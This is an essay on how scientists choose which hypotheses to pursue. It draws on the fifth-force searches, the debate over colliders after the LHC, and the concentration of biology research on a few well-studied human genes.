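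In July 1988, *From Mine Shafts to Cliffs* in Physics Today still considered the question open. It was no longer open by January 1990, when Orrin Fackler announced at a meeting that included many of the people working on the force that "The Fifth Force is dead", and nobody disagreed. The review *The Confrontation between General Relativity and Experiment* reports that numerous experiments were done and that all but two early ones gave negative results. For ranges between one metre and ten kilometres, the negative results set upper limits on any such force of between a thousandth and a millionth of the strength of gravity.

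The positive results lost out because negative results outnumbered them. Thieberger's sphere had also drifted at about a millimetre an hour in a place with no cliff, which suggests that something else was pushing it, and one critic calculated that a temperature difference of 0.0037°C could drive a current strong enough to move it. But Thieberger had controlled the temperature more tightly than that, and nobody showed what had moved the sphere. Boynton later described his own effect as only marginally observed. According to *Short range gravitational fields*, Fischbach and his former student Carrick Talmadge accepted in 1992 that there was no evidence for the force, but thought that both anomalies still needed explaining.

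### Why physicists took it up

Allan Franklin, a physicist turned historian, wrote the main account of the episode in 1993, and Fischbach added his own recollections to the second edition. Franklin found that attitudes in 1986 ranged from flat rejection to enthusiasm. He argues that scientists need not believe a hypothesis, or even the evidence for it, to work on it. He thinks this one was worth investigating mainly because it had some evidence behind it, but also because it resembled a successful earlier theory of the nuclear force and fit existing attempts to modify gravity.

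King (2025), in *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models*, quotes Franklin's summary, which lists ease of testing alongside the interest, importance and plausibility of a hypothesis and its fit with ongoing research. Franklin uses "ease" to mean both that the idea of the test is simple, even if the details are complex, and that experimenters can use existing apparatus, small modifications of it or a fairly modest new investment. He does not rank the reasons, and he adds that a sufficiently important hypothesis may justify building entirely new apparatus. King objects that such a permissive list can hardly be wrong, and that it describes what scientists do without helping them decide which hypotheses to pursue.

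I think the episode supports treating ease of testing as a secondary reason to pursue a hypothesis. A torsion balance could just as easily test whether red objects fall faster than blue ones, but nobody ran that test. The correlation in Eötvös's data made the fifth force interesting, and the ease of testing made it reasonable for sceptics to investigate.

The disagreement between the first two results kept people working too. Franklin speculates that if Thieberger had also found nothing, the two experiments might well have ended the matter in early 1987.

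### What a cheap refutation leaves behind

The best argument for testing easy hypotheses first is that refuting one makes room for other ideas and the work improves the instruments. Both happened here to some extent. Theorists had been deriving similar forces from supersymmetry and from theories with extra dimensions, so the new limits constrained much more than Fischbach's original proposal. Physicists had good reason to measure gravity over these distances anyway. *Resource Letter PTG-1* (2010) notes that planetary orbits tightly constrain any new force with a range above about 1,000 kilometres, but are of little use for one that fades within a few hundred metres.

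This made the experiments close to what Fischer calls a no-lose situation, in which researchers learn something significant from every foreseeable outcome. A positive result would have revealed a new force, and a negative one tightened the limits on departures from Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity. Fischer also counts new instruments, new methods and trained researchers as indirect gains. The Washington group kept refining its torsion balances long after physicists had abandoned the fifth force, and Talmadge earned a doctorate through the reanalysis.

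An easy test can show that a hypothesis is false without explaining the observation that prompted it, and Eötvös's results still have no agreed explanation. *The Eötvös Paradox* (2019) reports a consensus that his experiment had no obvious flaws and that the 1986 reanalysis was correct, even though there is no credible evidence for the force. Robert Dicke, who had led one of the precise experiments using the Sun, suggested with a colleague that uneven temperatures had disturbed the balance. Fischbach's group doubted that such a disturbance could have stayed constant through measurements that must have taken at least 150 days. *Significance of Composition-Dependent Effects in Fifth-Force Searches* (Fischbach, Gruenwald and colleagues, 2020) called for another round of experiments, each comparing at least three pairs of materials.

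The whole effort also took more work than any one experiment. Fischbach and his co-workers compiled a bibliography of more than 800 papers from before 1992 related to the searches. Some of that work would have happened anyway, but much of it took the time of physicists who could have been doing something else. Ideas that are easy to test attract many experimenters, and the tenth experiment to find nothing taught physicists less than the second.

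The two halves of the argument also conflict. A test that uses existing equipment costs little partly because nobody has to invent anything, so it produces few new instruments. The experiments that improved the instruments most were those that required better performance from them. The prospect of better instruments is therefore a reason to do demanding experiments, including expensive ones, but little reason to favour easy tests as such.

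### Who ought to do the testing

Ease also depends on who is doing the test. Fischbach was a theorist and could reread Eötvös's paper, but he needed other people to build balances. Marina DiMarco and Kareem Khalifa made this dependence central to an account they published in 2022, which Fischer discusses. They propose that when a question has a certain feature, some scientists with a certain capability have an obligation to pursue it. If a pandemic threatens, for example, people can fairly criticise scientists who are able to work on a vaccine but don't. They also propose prohibitions, such as one against experiments that make animals suffer needlessly. A weightier norm can override any of these obligations or prohibitions.

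On this view, the fifth force gave physicists who already had sensitive balances a reason to act that other physicists lacked. Not all of them would have had to work on it, since the obligation falls on *some* of those who are able. But the account needs a further rule for when a question is important enough to create an obligation, and another for settling conflicts between obligations. Fischer argues that a comparison of gains and costs already includes this weighing.

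He also thinks that cost is the more general notion. When nobody yet has the capability to answer a question, whether that capability is worth acquiring depends on what it would cost. Nobody could do Thieberger's experiment before 1986, because his floating sphere was a new type of instrument for this purpose, but he acquired the ability within the year.

Fischer is right about decisions on what to build or learn. But money cannot always buy an ability quickly. Collins found that laser builders had to learn from people who already knew how, so any estimate of what the work requires has to include years of training. We also cannot tell from the cost whom to criticise if nobody does the work. DiMarco and Khalifa's account is more useful for that, because it assigns the duty to people who could have acted.

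### If each test had cost a hundred times more

Fischer distinguishes judging what a project is worth before anyone has pursued it from judging it by how it turned out. Scientists need the first kind of judgement when they choose what to pursue. In hindsight, someone may call the work on the fifth force a waste because the force does not exist, or well worth the effort because they admire the later torsion balances. In 1986, scientists had a striking correlation, an anomaly in a mine, a factor of 15 that didn't fit and a range of distances over which they had tested gravity poorly.

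Some invented numbers show how much the price matters. Suppose that one good test costs 1 unit, that discovering a new force would be worth 5,000 units, and that a tighter limit on such forces would be worth 5. If the force has a probability *p*, and the test is decisive, its expected value is

5,000 · p + 5 · (1 − p)

If the test costs 1, even someone certain that the force does not exist should run it, because the tighter limit alone is worth more than that. If it costs 100, it is worth running only if *p* is above about 1.9%. An enthusiast who put *p* at 5% would still run it, but a sceptic who put it at 0.1% would not.

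So a hundredfold increase would not automatically have made the effort unjustified, but physicists would then have had to agree on how plausible the force was, which they could not do. Without the increase, an enthusiast and a sceptic could disagree completely about the force and still both have good reason to look for it.

If the experiments had cost more, the answer would also have been less reliable, because physicists could have paid for perhaps only one or two, and the first two contradicted each other. They resolved the disagreement by repeating the tests with other materials, at other sites and by other methods, which they could do only because each test was cheap. If Thieberger's experiment, in which a copper ball drifted across a tank, had been the only one, physicists might have taken the fifth force seriously for years.

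A more expensive experiment would not necessarily have been a better test, either. Some physicists proposed experiments in orbit, which they expected to be more sensitive, but a later analysis found that experiments in space could not detect the fifth force. A force that reaches a few hundred metres is easiest to detect beside a large mass of rock, such as a cliff, which costs nothing to use. The fifth force is therefore an unusually favourable case for starting with easy tests, because the informative experiments were also cheap.

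## Particle physics after the affordable tests

The fifth force was cheap to look for because it would have acted over hundreds of metres. Particle physicists study distances far smaller than an atom, which requires colliding particles at very high energies. In 2012 they used the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, to discover the Higgs boson, the last undiscovered particle in their main theory. They have found no new fundamental particles since, and a collider with much higher energy is decades away. In the meantime they can keep testing what the LHC can test, raise money for a bigger machine, or work on theories that nobody can test yet.

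### Where the Standard Model should fail

Particle physicists' main theory, the Standard Model, classifies all the known fundamental particles and describes every known force except gravity. Gravity between particles is normally too weak to matter, but it should become important at extremely small distances, which physicists can probe only with extremely high-energy collisions. They therefore expect the Standard Model's predictions to fail at some energy. Fischer explains that they are eager to find that energy, because a failure would point to new phenomena.

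Gravity should matter at about 10¹⁸ gigaelectronvolts (GeV). A proton's mass is equivalent to roughly one GeV, and the LHC reaches about 14,000 GeV. Particles gain energy over the distance they are accelerated, so higher energies need larger machines. Fischer cites an estimate by Zimmermann that a collider for this energy would be about 10¹⁰ metres in size, or 26 times the distance to the Moon. That estimate assumes far stronger acceleration than the LHC can provide. With magnets like the LHC's, the ring would have to be about 200 light years around.

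No government could build such a machine. The Standard Model leaves out gravity, so there is good reason to think it fails somewhere, but that gives physicists no reason to expect the failure at an energy they can reach.

### The promise of naturalness

For decades, physicists thought they had a separate reason to expect new particles nearby, which they called naturalness. It concerns the mass of the Higgs boson. In the mathematics of the Standard Model, other particles contribute to this mass, and their contributions grow with the highest energy at which the theory still holds, Λ. Leaving out numerical factors,

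(observed mass)² = (starting mass)² + contributions of about Λ²

The observed mass of the Higgs boson is 125 GeV. If the Standard Model holds all the way to 10¹⁸ GeV, the quantum contributions to the squared mass are about 10³⁶ GeV², and the starting value has to cancel them almost exactly to leave about 10⁴ GeV². This is like two unrelated numbers agreeing in their first thirty or so digits. Many physicists thought this needed an explanation, although it isn't a contradiction.

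New particles not far above the Higgs mass could provide one. If they changed the theory at 1,000 GeV, the two terms would need to cancel only to about one part in 64. The leading candidates came from supersymmetry, a family of theories in which every known particle has a partner whose contribution largely cancels its own. Physicists had discussed the problem since the late 1970s, and many concluded that existing or planned colliders should find the partners.

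They also had a much stronger argument that the LHC would find *something*. Without the Higgs boson or a replacement for it, the Standard Model would have given impossible probabilities at energies within the LHC's range. Fischer counts this as a no-lose situation.

The LHC found the Higgs boson but none of the partners. King reports that its experiments have excluded partners of the top quark, the heaviest known particle, up to around 1,000 GeV. Such results can't refute naturalness, because the argument sets no sharp upper limit on the new particles' masses. In the rough formula above, particles at 10,000 GeV would leave a cancellation of only one part in 6,400. A supporter could therefore expect the particles to be just above the range already excluded. But each time that range grows, physicists have to accept a closer cancellation even if the particles exist, so they have less reason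 to expect particles that would prevent one. According to King, there is now no widely accepted argument that new physics should appear below 100,000 GeV, the highest energy planned for a future collider.

Physicists had good reason to search at the energies they could reach, since they could not search at any others, but they needed separate evidence that new particles were probably there. Naturalness seemed to provide it, and its predicted energies came from the Higgs mass, not from what CERN's collider could reach. But the argument relied on a judgement that a large coincidence was unlikely, which nobody could check independently. Physicists also had an obvious motive not to question it, because it implied that they could afford the next discovery. Someone who thinks a discovery has a 50% chance instead of 5% should be willing to pay ten times as much to look for it.

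Naturalness also gave physicists a reason to expect supersymmetry, which appealed to them partly because it would make the Higgs mass natural. Fischer notes that critics saw this mutual support as potentially pathological, because the naturalness principle had weak foundations and experiments kept failing to confirm supersymmetry.

### Ugly models

With no higher-energy collider available soon, theorists have changed what they work on. King describes a shift from simple, general theories to complicated, narrow, ad hoc models, which he calls ugly. In an ad hoc model, theorists introduce assumptions just to solve one problem or to survive a failed test.

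One of his examples concerns dark matter, the unseen matter whose gravity would explain many astronomical observations. The simplest version of supersymmetry included a suitable particle, but experiments have effectively excluded it. Theorists then added another field, which gave them more adjustable quantities and so more ways to fit the data. When researchers sampled 25 million combinations of these quantities in 2018, only about 2,500 were still possible. That fraction, one in 10,000, depends on how they chose the sample, so it isn't the probability that the model is true. But it does show that theorists are working on what is left after the more attractive options failed. If experiments rule out the remaining combinations, theorists can add yet another field.

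King nevertheless defends this as a rational response. He attributes it partly to a demand for testable models and partly to a demand for radically new approaches, which he thinks physicists are right to value because the old ones have not led to discoveries. For example, theorists worked on the relaxion because it was a new way to explain the Higgs mass. The relaxion is a hypothetical field that would have changed slowly in the early universe and come to rest when the Higgs mass was still small. Theorists pursued it even though, in the minimal model, the universe has to grow by a factor of about 2.7 some 10³³ times in a row, while most cosmological models need only 50 or 60 such steps. King thinks that either novelty or easy testability can be enough to justify work on a model that might solve an existing problem.

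The case for easy tests is strongest when physicists already have the equipment or material they need. Some looked for magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, in a discarded piece of LHC pipe because it was available. CERN's ALPHA experiment tested whether antimatter falls upwards by releasing trapped antihydrogen atoms and comparing how many escaped through the top and bottom of the trap. If antimatter falls like ordinary matter, about 80% should leave through the bottom. As almost everyone expected, the results ruled out a repulsion as strong as normal gravity. CERN was already producing antiprotons, so the test didn't require a new accelerator.

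Years of theoretical work are harder to justify in the same way. In 2015, an LHC experiment found a hint that certain particles decayed into electrons more often than into muons, heavier relatives of the electron. The Standard Model predicts equal rates. The hint became stronger in 2021 and drew more than 1,300 citations, and theorists proposed models that explained it but not much else. Later analyses agreed with the Standard Model. Any one of the papers proposing these models may have been a sensible use of a theorist's time, but together they took up a lot of the field's attention. King's criteria can show that some physicists should work on such a model, but not how many.

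### Searching where the method works

Experimenters face a similar choice when searching for dark matter. The philosopher Siska De Baerdemaeker, whose account Fischer discusses, describes some of these searches as method-driven. Scientists usually choose a method to suit what they know about their target. Physicists know very little about dark matter, so at the LHC they start with the method and ask what properties dark matter would need for collisions to reveal it. They can search without believing that dark matter has these properties, as long as they believe they could detect it if it did.

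This resembles the drunkard looking for his coin under the lamp-post, except that he knew it was somewhere else. Suppose there is a 20% chance that dark matter is of a kind the LHC could produce, and that a search would find it 90% of the time if so. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2.4%. Physicists have learned a lot about what dark matter isn't, and have a good reason to look elsewhere. If the initial chance was only 1%, the same search reduces it to 0.1%, and they have learned very little.

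A method-driven search is therefore reasonable if the method can test a substantial share of the possibilities, or if it costs so little that a small share is enough. It becomes the streetlight effect if physicists have ruled out most of what their equipment could detect and continue mainly because they have it. The planned LHC upgrade will improve sensitivity by providing about ten times as much data, but King says that expectations of new particles are low.

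Some physicists have found inexpensive ways to search more widely. The large LHC detectors can miss certain long-lived particles, so a team installed a small detector called FASER further down the tunnel. It has found no sign of new physics, but it was the first experiment to observe neutrinos from a collider, which are hard to detect because they rarely interact with matter. Others are using small, low-energy experiments to look for very light particles called axions.

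### Which experiments are worth building

Physicists sometimes have to judge an experiment long before they can run it. In *Pursuitworthy Experiments*, Fischer (2026) starts from Peirce's idea of weighing expected gains against costs and asks which features of an experiment indicate each. The expected gain is higher if the signal stands out clearly from the background, the measurements are precise, and interpreting them takes few doubtful assumptions. Broad sensitivity also helps, because an experiment that responds to many conditions is more likely to reveal something unexpected. Astronomers discovered pulsars in 1967, for example, with a radio telescope that could record unusually rapid changes. Costs are lower if the design is simple and the experiment continues earlier work, so that scientists can reuse equipment and skills.

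These features often conflict. An experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, measured the muon's magnetism more precisely than ever before, but it can't be used for anything else. Extra precision also usually requires more shielding, which makes an experiment more complicated. Fischer thinks that testing a specific hypothesis most needs precision and a clear signal, while exploration benefits more from broad sensitivity.

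He also warns against choosing the simpler of two experiments when they do different things. A Penning trap, which physicists use to measure the magnetism of the electron, is the size of a small car, but it can't replace a collider. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, adds that scientists should not judge a facility by a single research question, since it may address several and raise others nobody had thought of.

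The Future Circular Collider (FCC), CERN's proposed successor to the LHC, would be a 91-kilometre ring under France and Switzerland. Superinteressante's *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo* describes a plan for two machines. The first, FCC-ee, would run from about 2045 to 2070 and collide electrons with their antiparticles, positrons, at up to 365 GeV. This is much less than the LHC's energy, but the collisions would be cleaner, so physicists could study the Higgs boson in far more detail. They would then replace FCC-ee with FCC-hh, which would collide protons at 100,000 GeV in the same tunnel.

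By Fischer's criteria, FCC-ee would offer a clear signal and high precision, while FCC-hh would explore a wide range of new energies. Neither is simple, but both continue earlier work. CERN built the LHC in the tunnel that had held LEP, an electron–positron ring. Stephen Myers, an accelerator engineer whom Fischer cites, compares LEP with a rival at Stanford, the first linear electron–positron collider. LEP quickly reached its planned collision rate because engineers had a lot of experience with rings, while the Stanford machine took much longer to improve. Continuity doesn't make the results more valuable, though, and choosing projects for it favours whatever physicists already know how to build.

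Swissinfo's *Un anillo para descifrar el cosmos* reports that the CERN Council backed FCC-ee as its preferred next flagship project on 22 May 2026, with a final decision expected in 2028. The collider could need as much electricity as a city of 700,000 people. In October, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) put the cost at about €16 billion and reported that CERN faced difficult funding negotiations. Swissinfo's *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* gives a matching figure of 15 billion Swiss francs for the first phase alone. Even if the European Union contributed as much as CERN hoped, CERN would still be about 4 billion francs short. Fischer cites at least $30 billion for a project that could last up to 70 years.

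CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, told Swissinfo that particle physicists clearly agree on the Future Circular Collider (FCC). Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, also considers the scientific case clear, though she thinks the machine is far from guaranteed to be built. But agreement among particle physicists doesn't show that the same money would produce less knowledge in biology or astronomy, and Fischer doubts that anyone could compare them.

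The LHC was bound to find either the Higgs boson or something in its place. FCC-ee would certainly measure the Higgs boson more precisely, and it might reveal something new, but physicists no longer have a good argument that it will. The decision whether to build it therefore depends heavily on how much a precise measurement is worth if it only agrees with the Standard Model. Fischer argues that the lack of discoveries since 2012 is not enough to reject new colliders, because nobody knows what physicists will find at higher energies. This is a better defence of FCC-hh than of FCC-ee, which would run at lower energies than the LHC.

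The philosopher Jamie Shaw, whose work Fischer discusses, doubts that anyone can estimate the value of such projects. He cites studies in which reviewers' scores predicted the success of research to some degree over periods shorter than five years, but not over longer ones. He concludes that choosing between long-term projects in basic research is a matter of taste. Fischer replies that basic research has deadlines too. CERN plans to shut down the LHC in 2041, and without a new collider young physicists would have nothing comparable to train on. This is a good reason not to delay the decision too long, but it doesn't make the results of the FCC easier to predict.

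The Superconducting Super Collider in Texas shows that a project can be cancelled even when a discovery is almost certain. Physicists expected it to find the Higgs boson or something else in its place, as they later expected of the LHC. Construction began in 1991, but the projected costs rose sharply, and the US Congress cancelled it in 1993. Myers blames poor planning, disagreement among scientists, and the choice of a site with no existing accelerators. He believes the project would have been a great success at Fermilab, but Fischer leaves that question open.

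The cancellation also shows a disadvantage of relying on one large experiment. If a government cancels one of a hundred small experiments, scientists still get the results of the other ninety-nine, but if it cancels a half-built collider, they lose almost everything they hoped to learn from it, as well as the money already spent. Physicists should therefore reduce the expected gain from a collider to allow for the chance that funders will not finish it.

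### Theories that nobody can test yet

Even FCC-hh would reach only about one ten-trillionth of the energy at which gravity should matter. This is a problem for string theory, which treats particles as vibrations of tiny strings and aims to describe gravity together with the other forces. If physicists worked only on theories they could easily test, they would have to give up string theory.

The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom Fischer cites, argues that scope, simplicity and potential explanatory power are relevant to whether a theory is worth pursuing, while its fit with the evidence matters more for whether to accept it. This gives theorists some reason to pursue a theory that might explain all the forces together, even before anyone can test it. Theoretical work also costs much less than a collider, so even a small chance of success can justify some of it.

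Theories can also become testable later. Physicists predicted the Higgs mechanism in the 1960s but did not find the boson until 2012. King adds that new ways of testing a theory sometimes appear unexpectedly, such as experiments that imitate black holes. He thinks it reasonable for some physicists to work on elegant theories they can't readily test, while others make the most of existing experiments.

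The comparison with the Higgs boson only partly encourages string theorists. By the 1980s, physicists knew which energies would reveal the boson or a replacement and could design a machine to reach them, whereas nobody can design one that would reach the energies of quantum gravity. Supersymmetry also had broad scope and explanatory power, but the LHC found no sign of it. These virtues can justify paying some theorists to develop string theory and look for indirect tests, but they are not a reason to believe the theory and do little to support spending billions on a collider that could not test it directly.

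## Human genes and the habit of studying what is easy to study

Biologists neglect many human genes that they could already study, whereas particle physicists leave many theories untested because no machine can reach the energies needed. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes. Most research still concerns a small share of them, largely the ones that scientists were already studying before the Human Genome Project finished in 2003.

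Isserlin, Bader and colleagues (2011), in *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade*, measured how research was distributed across the protein kinases, a family of about 500 enzymes. The 50 most popular kinases accounted for 84% of papers on the family up to 2002, when biologists published the full list of its members. The same 50 still accounted for 74% in 2009, while the 300 least popular accounted for 5%. This concentration would be reasonable if those 50 were by far the most important, so judging it requires knowing why researchers study some genes more than others.

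### What predicts attention

In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues combined data from 36 sources. They collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each gene, such as its length and how much RNA (the gene's working copy) different tissues make from it. They trained a statistical model on 90% of the 12,948 genes with complete data and used it to predict the number of papers on each gene in the other 10%. They repeated this at least 400 times with different random splits.

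The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the actual numbers, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ordering of the genes. Just 15 of the features gave almost the same accuracy. They mostly described how abundant the gene's RNA and protein are, how long the gene is, whether the protein is charged or repels water, and how well people tolerate mutations in the gene.

Biologists had suspected that all 15 features affected how easy a gene was to study with traditional methods. For example, a protein that cells make in large amounts is easier to detect. But some of the features also indicate how important a gene is. If people rarely carry damaging mutations in a gene, they probably need it. The 0.64 therefore reflects importance as well as ease of study.

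Adding history to the model improved the predictions:

| Information in the model | Rank correlation with number of papers |
|---|---|
| The 430 features | 0.64 |
| Features and year of the first paper on the human gene | 0.75 |
| Features and years of the first papers on related genes in other species | 0.81 |
| Features and number of papers on related genes in other species | 0.87 |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because biologists often study a mouse gene to learn about its human counterpart.

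### Attention and medical importance

Stoeger and colleagues also checked whether attention goes to the genes that matter most. They used two signs of importance: that people seldom tolerate losing the gene, and that a genome-wide association study, which compares the DNA of many people, had linked it to a disease or other trait. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show these signs, but received 13 times as much attention.

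This comparison is rough because a yes-or-no sign does not measure how much more one gene matters than another. The figures for research funding are more persuasive. A model using the features of genes and the history of related genes predicted spending by the US National Institutes of Health with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features describing known links to diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and the disease links alone gave 0.43. Even 0.43 may overstate the influence of disease, since scientists find more disease links for the genes they study more.

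About 27% of genes had never been the subject of a full publication. For 83% of these, public databases already contained data that could help someone plan an experiment, so a lack of technology cannot fully explain why they were neglected. A gene called C1orf106 has the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, but nobody had followed it up until shortly before the 2018 study.

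Newer measurements show little change. In *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025) applied the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, to database records of human protein functions. Inequality in these records stayed high from 2013 to 2022.

*Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) compared the 500 most studied genes with a sample from the less studied half of the genome. The less studied genes were typically about a quarter as active, and more of them were active mainly in particular tissues. They also tended to have evolved more recently. Such genes may be harder to study, because an experiment may need a specialised tissue and a laboratory animal may have no equivalent gene. But evolution has tolerated more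 changes in their proteins, which suggests that some of them are less important than the well-studied genes.

### Where neglected genes drop out

Genome-wide experiments should have corrected this imbalance, because they test thousands of genes at once, whether or not anyone has studied them. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, looked for the point where neglected genes disappear. They examined 909 papers covering four kinds of genome-wide experiment. For each paper, they compared the genes that gave a significant result, called hits, with the genes named in the title or abstract.

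Experiments often detected changes in the activity of neglected genes, but authors seldom highlighted those genes. In 148 papers on changes in gene activity, 18,295 genes showed a change at least once, and authors highlighted 161 of them. As a group, the 18,295 genes had previously been studied about as much as genes in general, while the 161 were much better known. Later papers that cited these experiments also focused mostly on well-known genes.

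The low number is not itself a sign of bias, because an abstract has room for only a few genes, and if nearly every human gene is a hit somewhere, being a hit is weak evidence of importance. Any bias would show in which genes the authors picked. The pattern also varied with the method. Association studies produced only 1,043 hits, and authors highlighted 413 of them, but those hits were already better studied than most genes.

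Richardson and colleagues found that, among papers focused on a single gene, those on less studied genes have typically received more citations since 2001. Scientists might avoid neglected genes because they expect the opposite. In genome-wide studies, highlighting a neglected gene made no significant difference to citations. These results do not prove that neglected genes are a good bet, because they cover only projects that ended in a paper and leave out, for example, a student who spends three years on an unknown protein and finds nothing.

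Earlier work had proposed 45 factors as influences on which genes researchers choose to study, and 33 of them were associated with which hits the authors highlighted. One of the most informative was whether Addgene, a large non-profit repository, stocked a plasmid (a ring of DNA that laboratories use to put a gene into cells) for the gene. Richardson and colleagues cautiously suggest that laboratories make such tools for the genes they already work on. They could not tell exactly where the authors dropped the other hits between the experiment and the finished paper.

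### How attention feeds on itself

Genome-wide experiments make the first test of every gene easy, but the next test is still much easier for some genes than for others. Brown and Peirson (2018), in *Improving Reproducibility and Candidate Selection in Transcriptomics Using Meta-analysis*, note that following up a candidate gene can take months or years, and that a wrong choice can be especially damaging to the career of the researcher who does the work. It is therefore sensible to choose a candidate that already has a reliable antibody, a strain of mice and a hundred papers. The project then adds another paper and perhaps another tool, which gives the next laboratory even more reason to choose the same gene.

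Stoeger and colleagues found that genes reported by 1991 made up 16% of all genes but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Scientists may have found some of these genes early because they were important. But even within families of closely related genes, the gene listed first, such as AKT1, usually has more papers than the one listed second, such as AKT2.

Isserlin and colleagues partly blame the way funders judge proposals. Applicants have to present preliminary results and explain how their project fits existing knowledge, which is difficult for a protein that nobody has studied. Reviewers often dismiss such projects as fishing expeditions. But changing the application requirements may not be enough, because Stoeger and colleagues found the same imbalance in research funded by exploratory grants that required no preliminary data.

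Laboratories also share their results, so whoever explores a new gene takes the risk while everyone benefits from the findings. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) modeled this in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*. Suppose five scientists each choose a project in each of two rounds. Everyone knows of one project worth 5 points a round. Any other project has a 60% chance of being worth nothing, a 20% chance of being worth 5 and a 20% chance of being worth 10. Several scientists can work on the same project without reducing its value. After the first round, everyone learns what the chosen projects were worth.

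A scientist who stays with the known project gets 10 points over the two rounds. If she is the only one to try an unknown project, she can expect 3 points in the first round and 6 in the second, or 9 in total. Her four colleagues can each expect 11, because they collect 5 in the first round and then switch if she has found something better. Exploring lowers her expected score by 1 point and raises her colleagues' combined score by 4, so nobody explores if each scientist considers only their own score.

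Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar effect in an online experiment. Players who were told in advance about a moderately good option were 56% less likely to find the best one than players who were given no information.

They then looked for the same pattern in the history of disease genes. In 1982 a study found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of one type of cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. Scientists concentrated on that lead and did not identify the real cause, ABCA1, until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, the early leads were weak. Scientists searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991.

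Two diseases are weak evidence, but the paper's main results, which cover 5,519 diseases, show the same pattern. Diseases with a middling early lead were 11 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than those with only weak leads, and took 1.7 years longer to reach one. The paper's introduction gives larger figures, 16 points and 2.8 years, for a set of 3,864 diseases.

Differences in early leads might reflect differences between the diseases themselves. To address this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that a human gene is cheaper to study if mice have a counterpart. Such genes appear in the literature 2.6 years earlier on average. Diseases for which more of these genes happened to be middling leads had fewer and later breakthroughs. The working paper has not been peer reviewed. Its definition of a breakthrough also depends partly on how many sources support a link between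 a gene and a disease, so a gene could qualify partly because scientists kept studying it.

### Dividing the work

The philosopher Philip Kitcher had already argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a group of sensible scientists can make a poor research community. He imagines chemists who all want to know the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. They all choose the method that gives each of them the better chance of success, but only the other one could have worked.

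Laudan's distinction allows the chemists to believe in one approach and pursue another, but Kitcher thinks this is not enough. He argues that a scientist who only wants true beliefs for herself should also pursue the theory that is more likely to be true, since working on a false one will probably lead her to more falsehoods. It becomes rational to work on the less promising theory only when she considers what her colleagues are doing. Kitcher's argument underrates Peirce's point that an unlikely hypothesis may be worth testing because the test is quick. But it does apply to neglected genes, where the less popular choice is usually also the more expensive one.

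An invented example shows how much a division of labour can help. Suppose that four scientists are looking for the cause of a disease. Of these, *n* work on an easy line of research, using well-known genes, and the other *m* work on a hard line, using neglected ones. The probabilities of success are

easy line: 0.6 · (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

hard line: 0.3 · (1 − 0.5ᵐ)

With the same number of scientists, the easy line is twice as likely to succeed as the hard line. But each additional scientist on a line raises its chance of success by half as much as the one before. The first scientist on the easy line adds 0.30, and the fourth adds less than 0.04. If all four choose the easy line, the chance of finding the cause is 0.56. If one moves to the hard line and the two lines succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.475 × 0.85, or 0.60. Moving a second scientist would reduce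 it to 0.57.

The scientists don't have to be unselfish for this to happen. Peirce warned that the economics of research change entirely when people work for personal distinction, but in Kitcher's model the change can be for the better. If everyone on a successful line has an equal chance of getting the credit, the fourth scientist's chance is 0.56/4, or 0.14, on the easy line and 0.15 on the hard one, so she moves. The other three stay, because each now has a chance of 0.175 on the easy line and would have only 0.11 as the second person on the hard one.

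The result depends on the assumption that the fourth scientist gets full credit for success even if the easy line also succeeds. If there were a single prize, and each line were equally likely to finish first when both succeeded, her chance of winning it on the hard line would fall to 0.11, and she would stay where she was. Kitcher avoids this complication by assuming that at most one method can succeed.

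Hoelzemann and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the idea that rivalry spreads people out. When an option became worthless if more than one player chose it, revealing a moderately good option no longer had a significant effect on how widely players explored. In their study of diseases, too, they found that a moderately good lead had an effect only where relatively few scientists were working. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, also favour a mixed community. In their model, mavericks who go their own way make the scientists who follow others more productive.

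Competition for credit works less well when a line of research yields almost nothing until enough people have joined it. Kitcher shows that a large community can then get stuck on the popular method, because one person working alone cannot achieve enough to make leaving it worthwhile. He proposes that the head of a laboratory move a whole group at once. Neglected proteins often present this problem, since the first laboratory to study one may have to spend years making antibodies and other tools before it can answer an interesting question.

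### In defence of easy subjects

Concentrating on a few subjects also saves money. Suppose the tools for studying a gene cost 10 units and each study costs 1 more. Ten studies of the same gene cost 20 units, while one study of each of ten genes costs 110. On the same budget, spreading the work evenly would leave biologists with far fewer studies. Isserlin and colleagues also accept that a well-known system can still produce revolutionary findings, though often only for people who know it in great technical detail. They cite the 1983 discovery that the working part of the enzyme ribonuclease P is RNA, when biologists generally expected enzymes to be proteins.

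The case for choosing research subjects by convenience is strongest for model organisms, species such as mice, fruit flies and yeast that many laboratories study with shared methods. Biologists use them largely because they are convenient, but what they learn often applies to humans. Stoeger and colleagues found that papers reporting a human gene for the first time were unusually likely to cite work on other species. When they added the dates of the first papers on related genes in those species to their model, the correlation between the predicted and actual dates of the first reports on human genes rose from 0.48 to 0.71.

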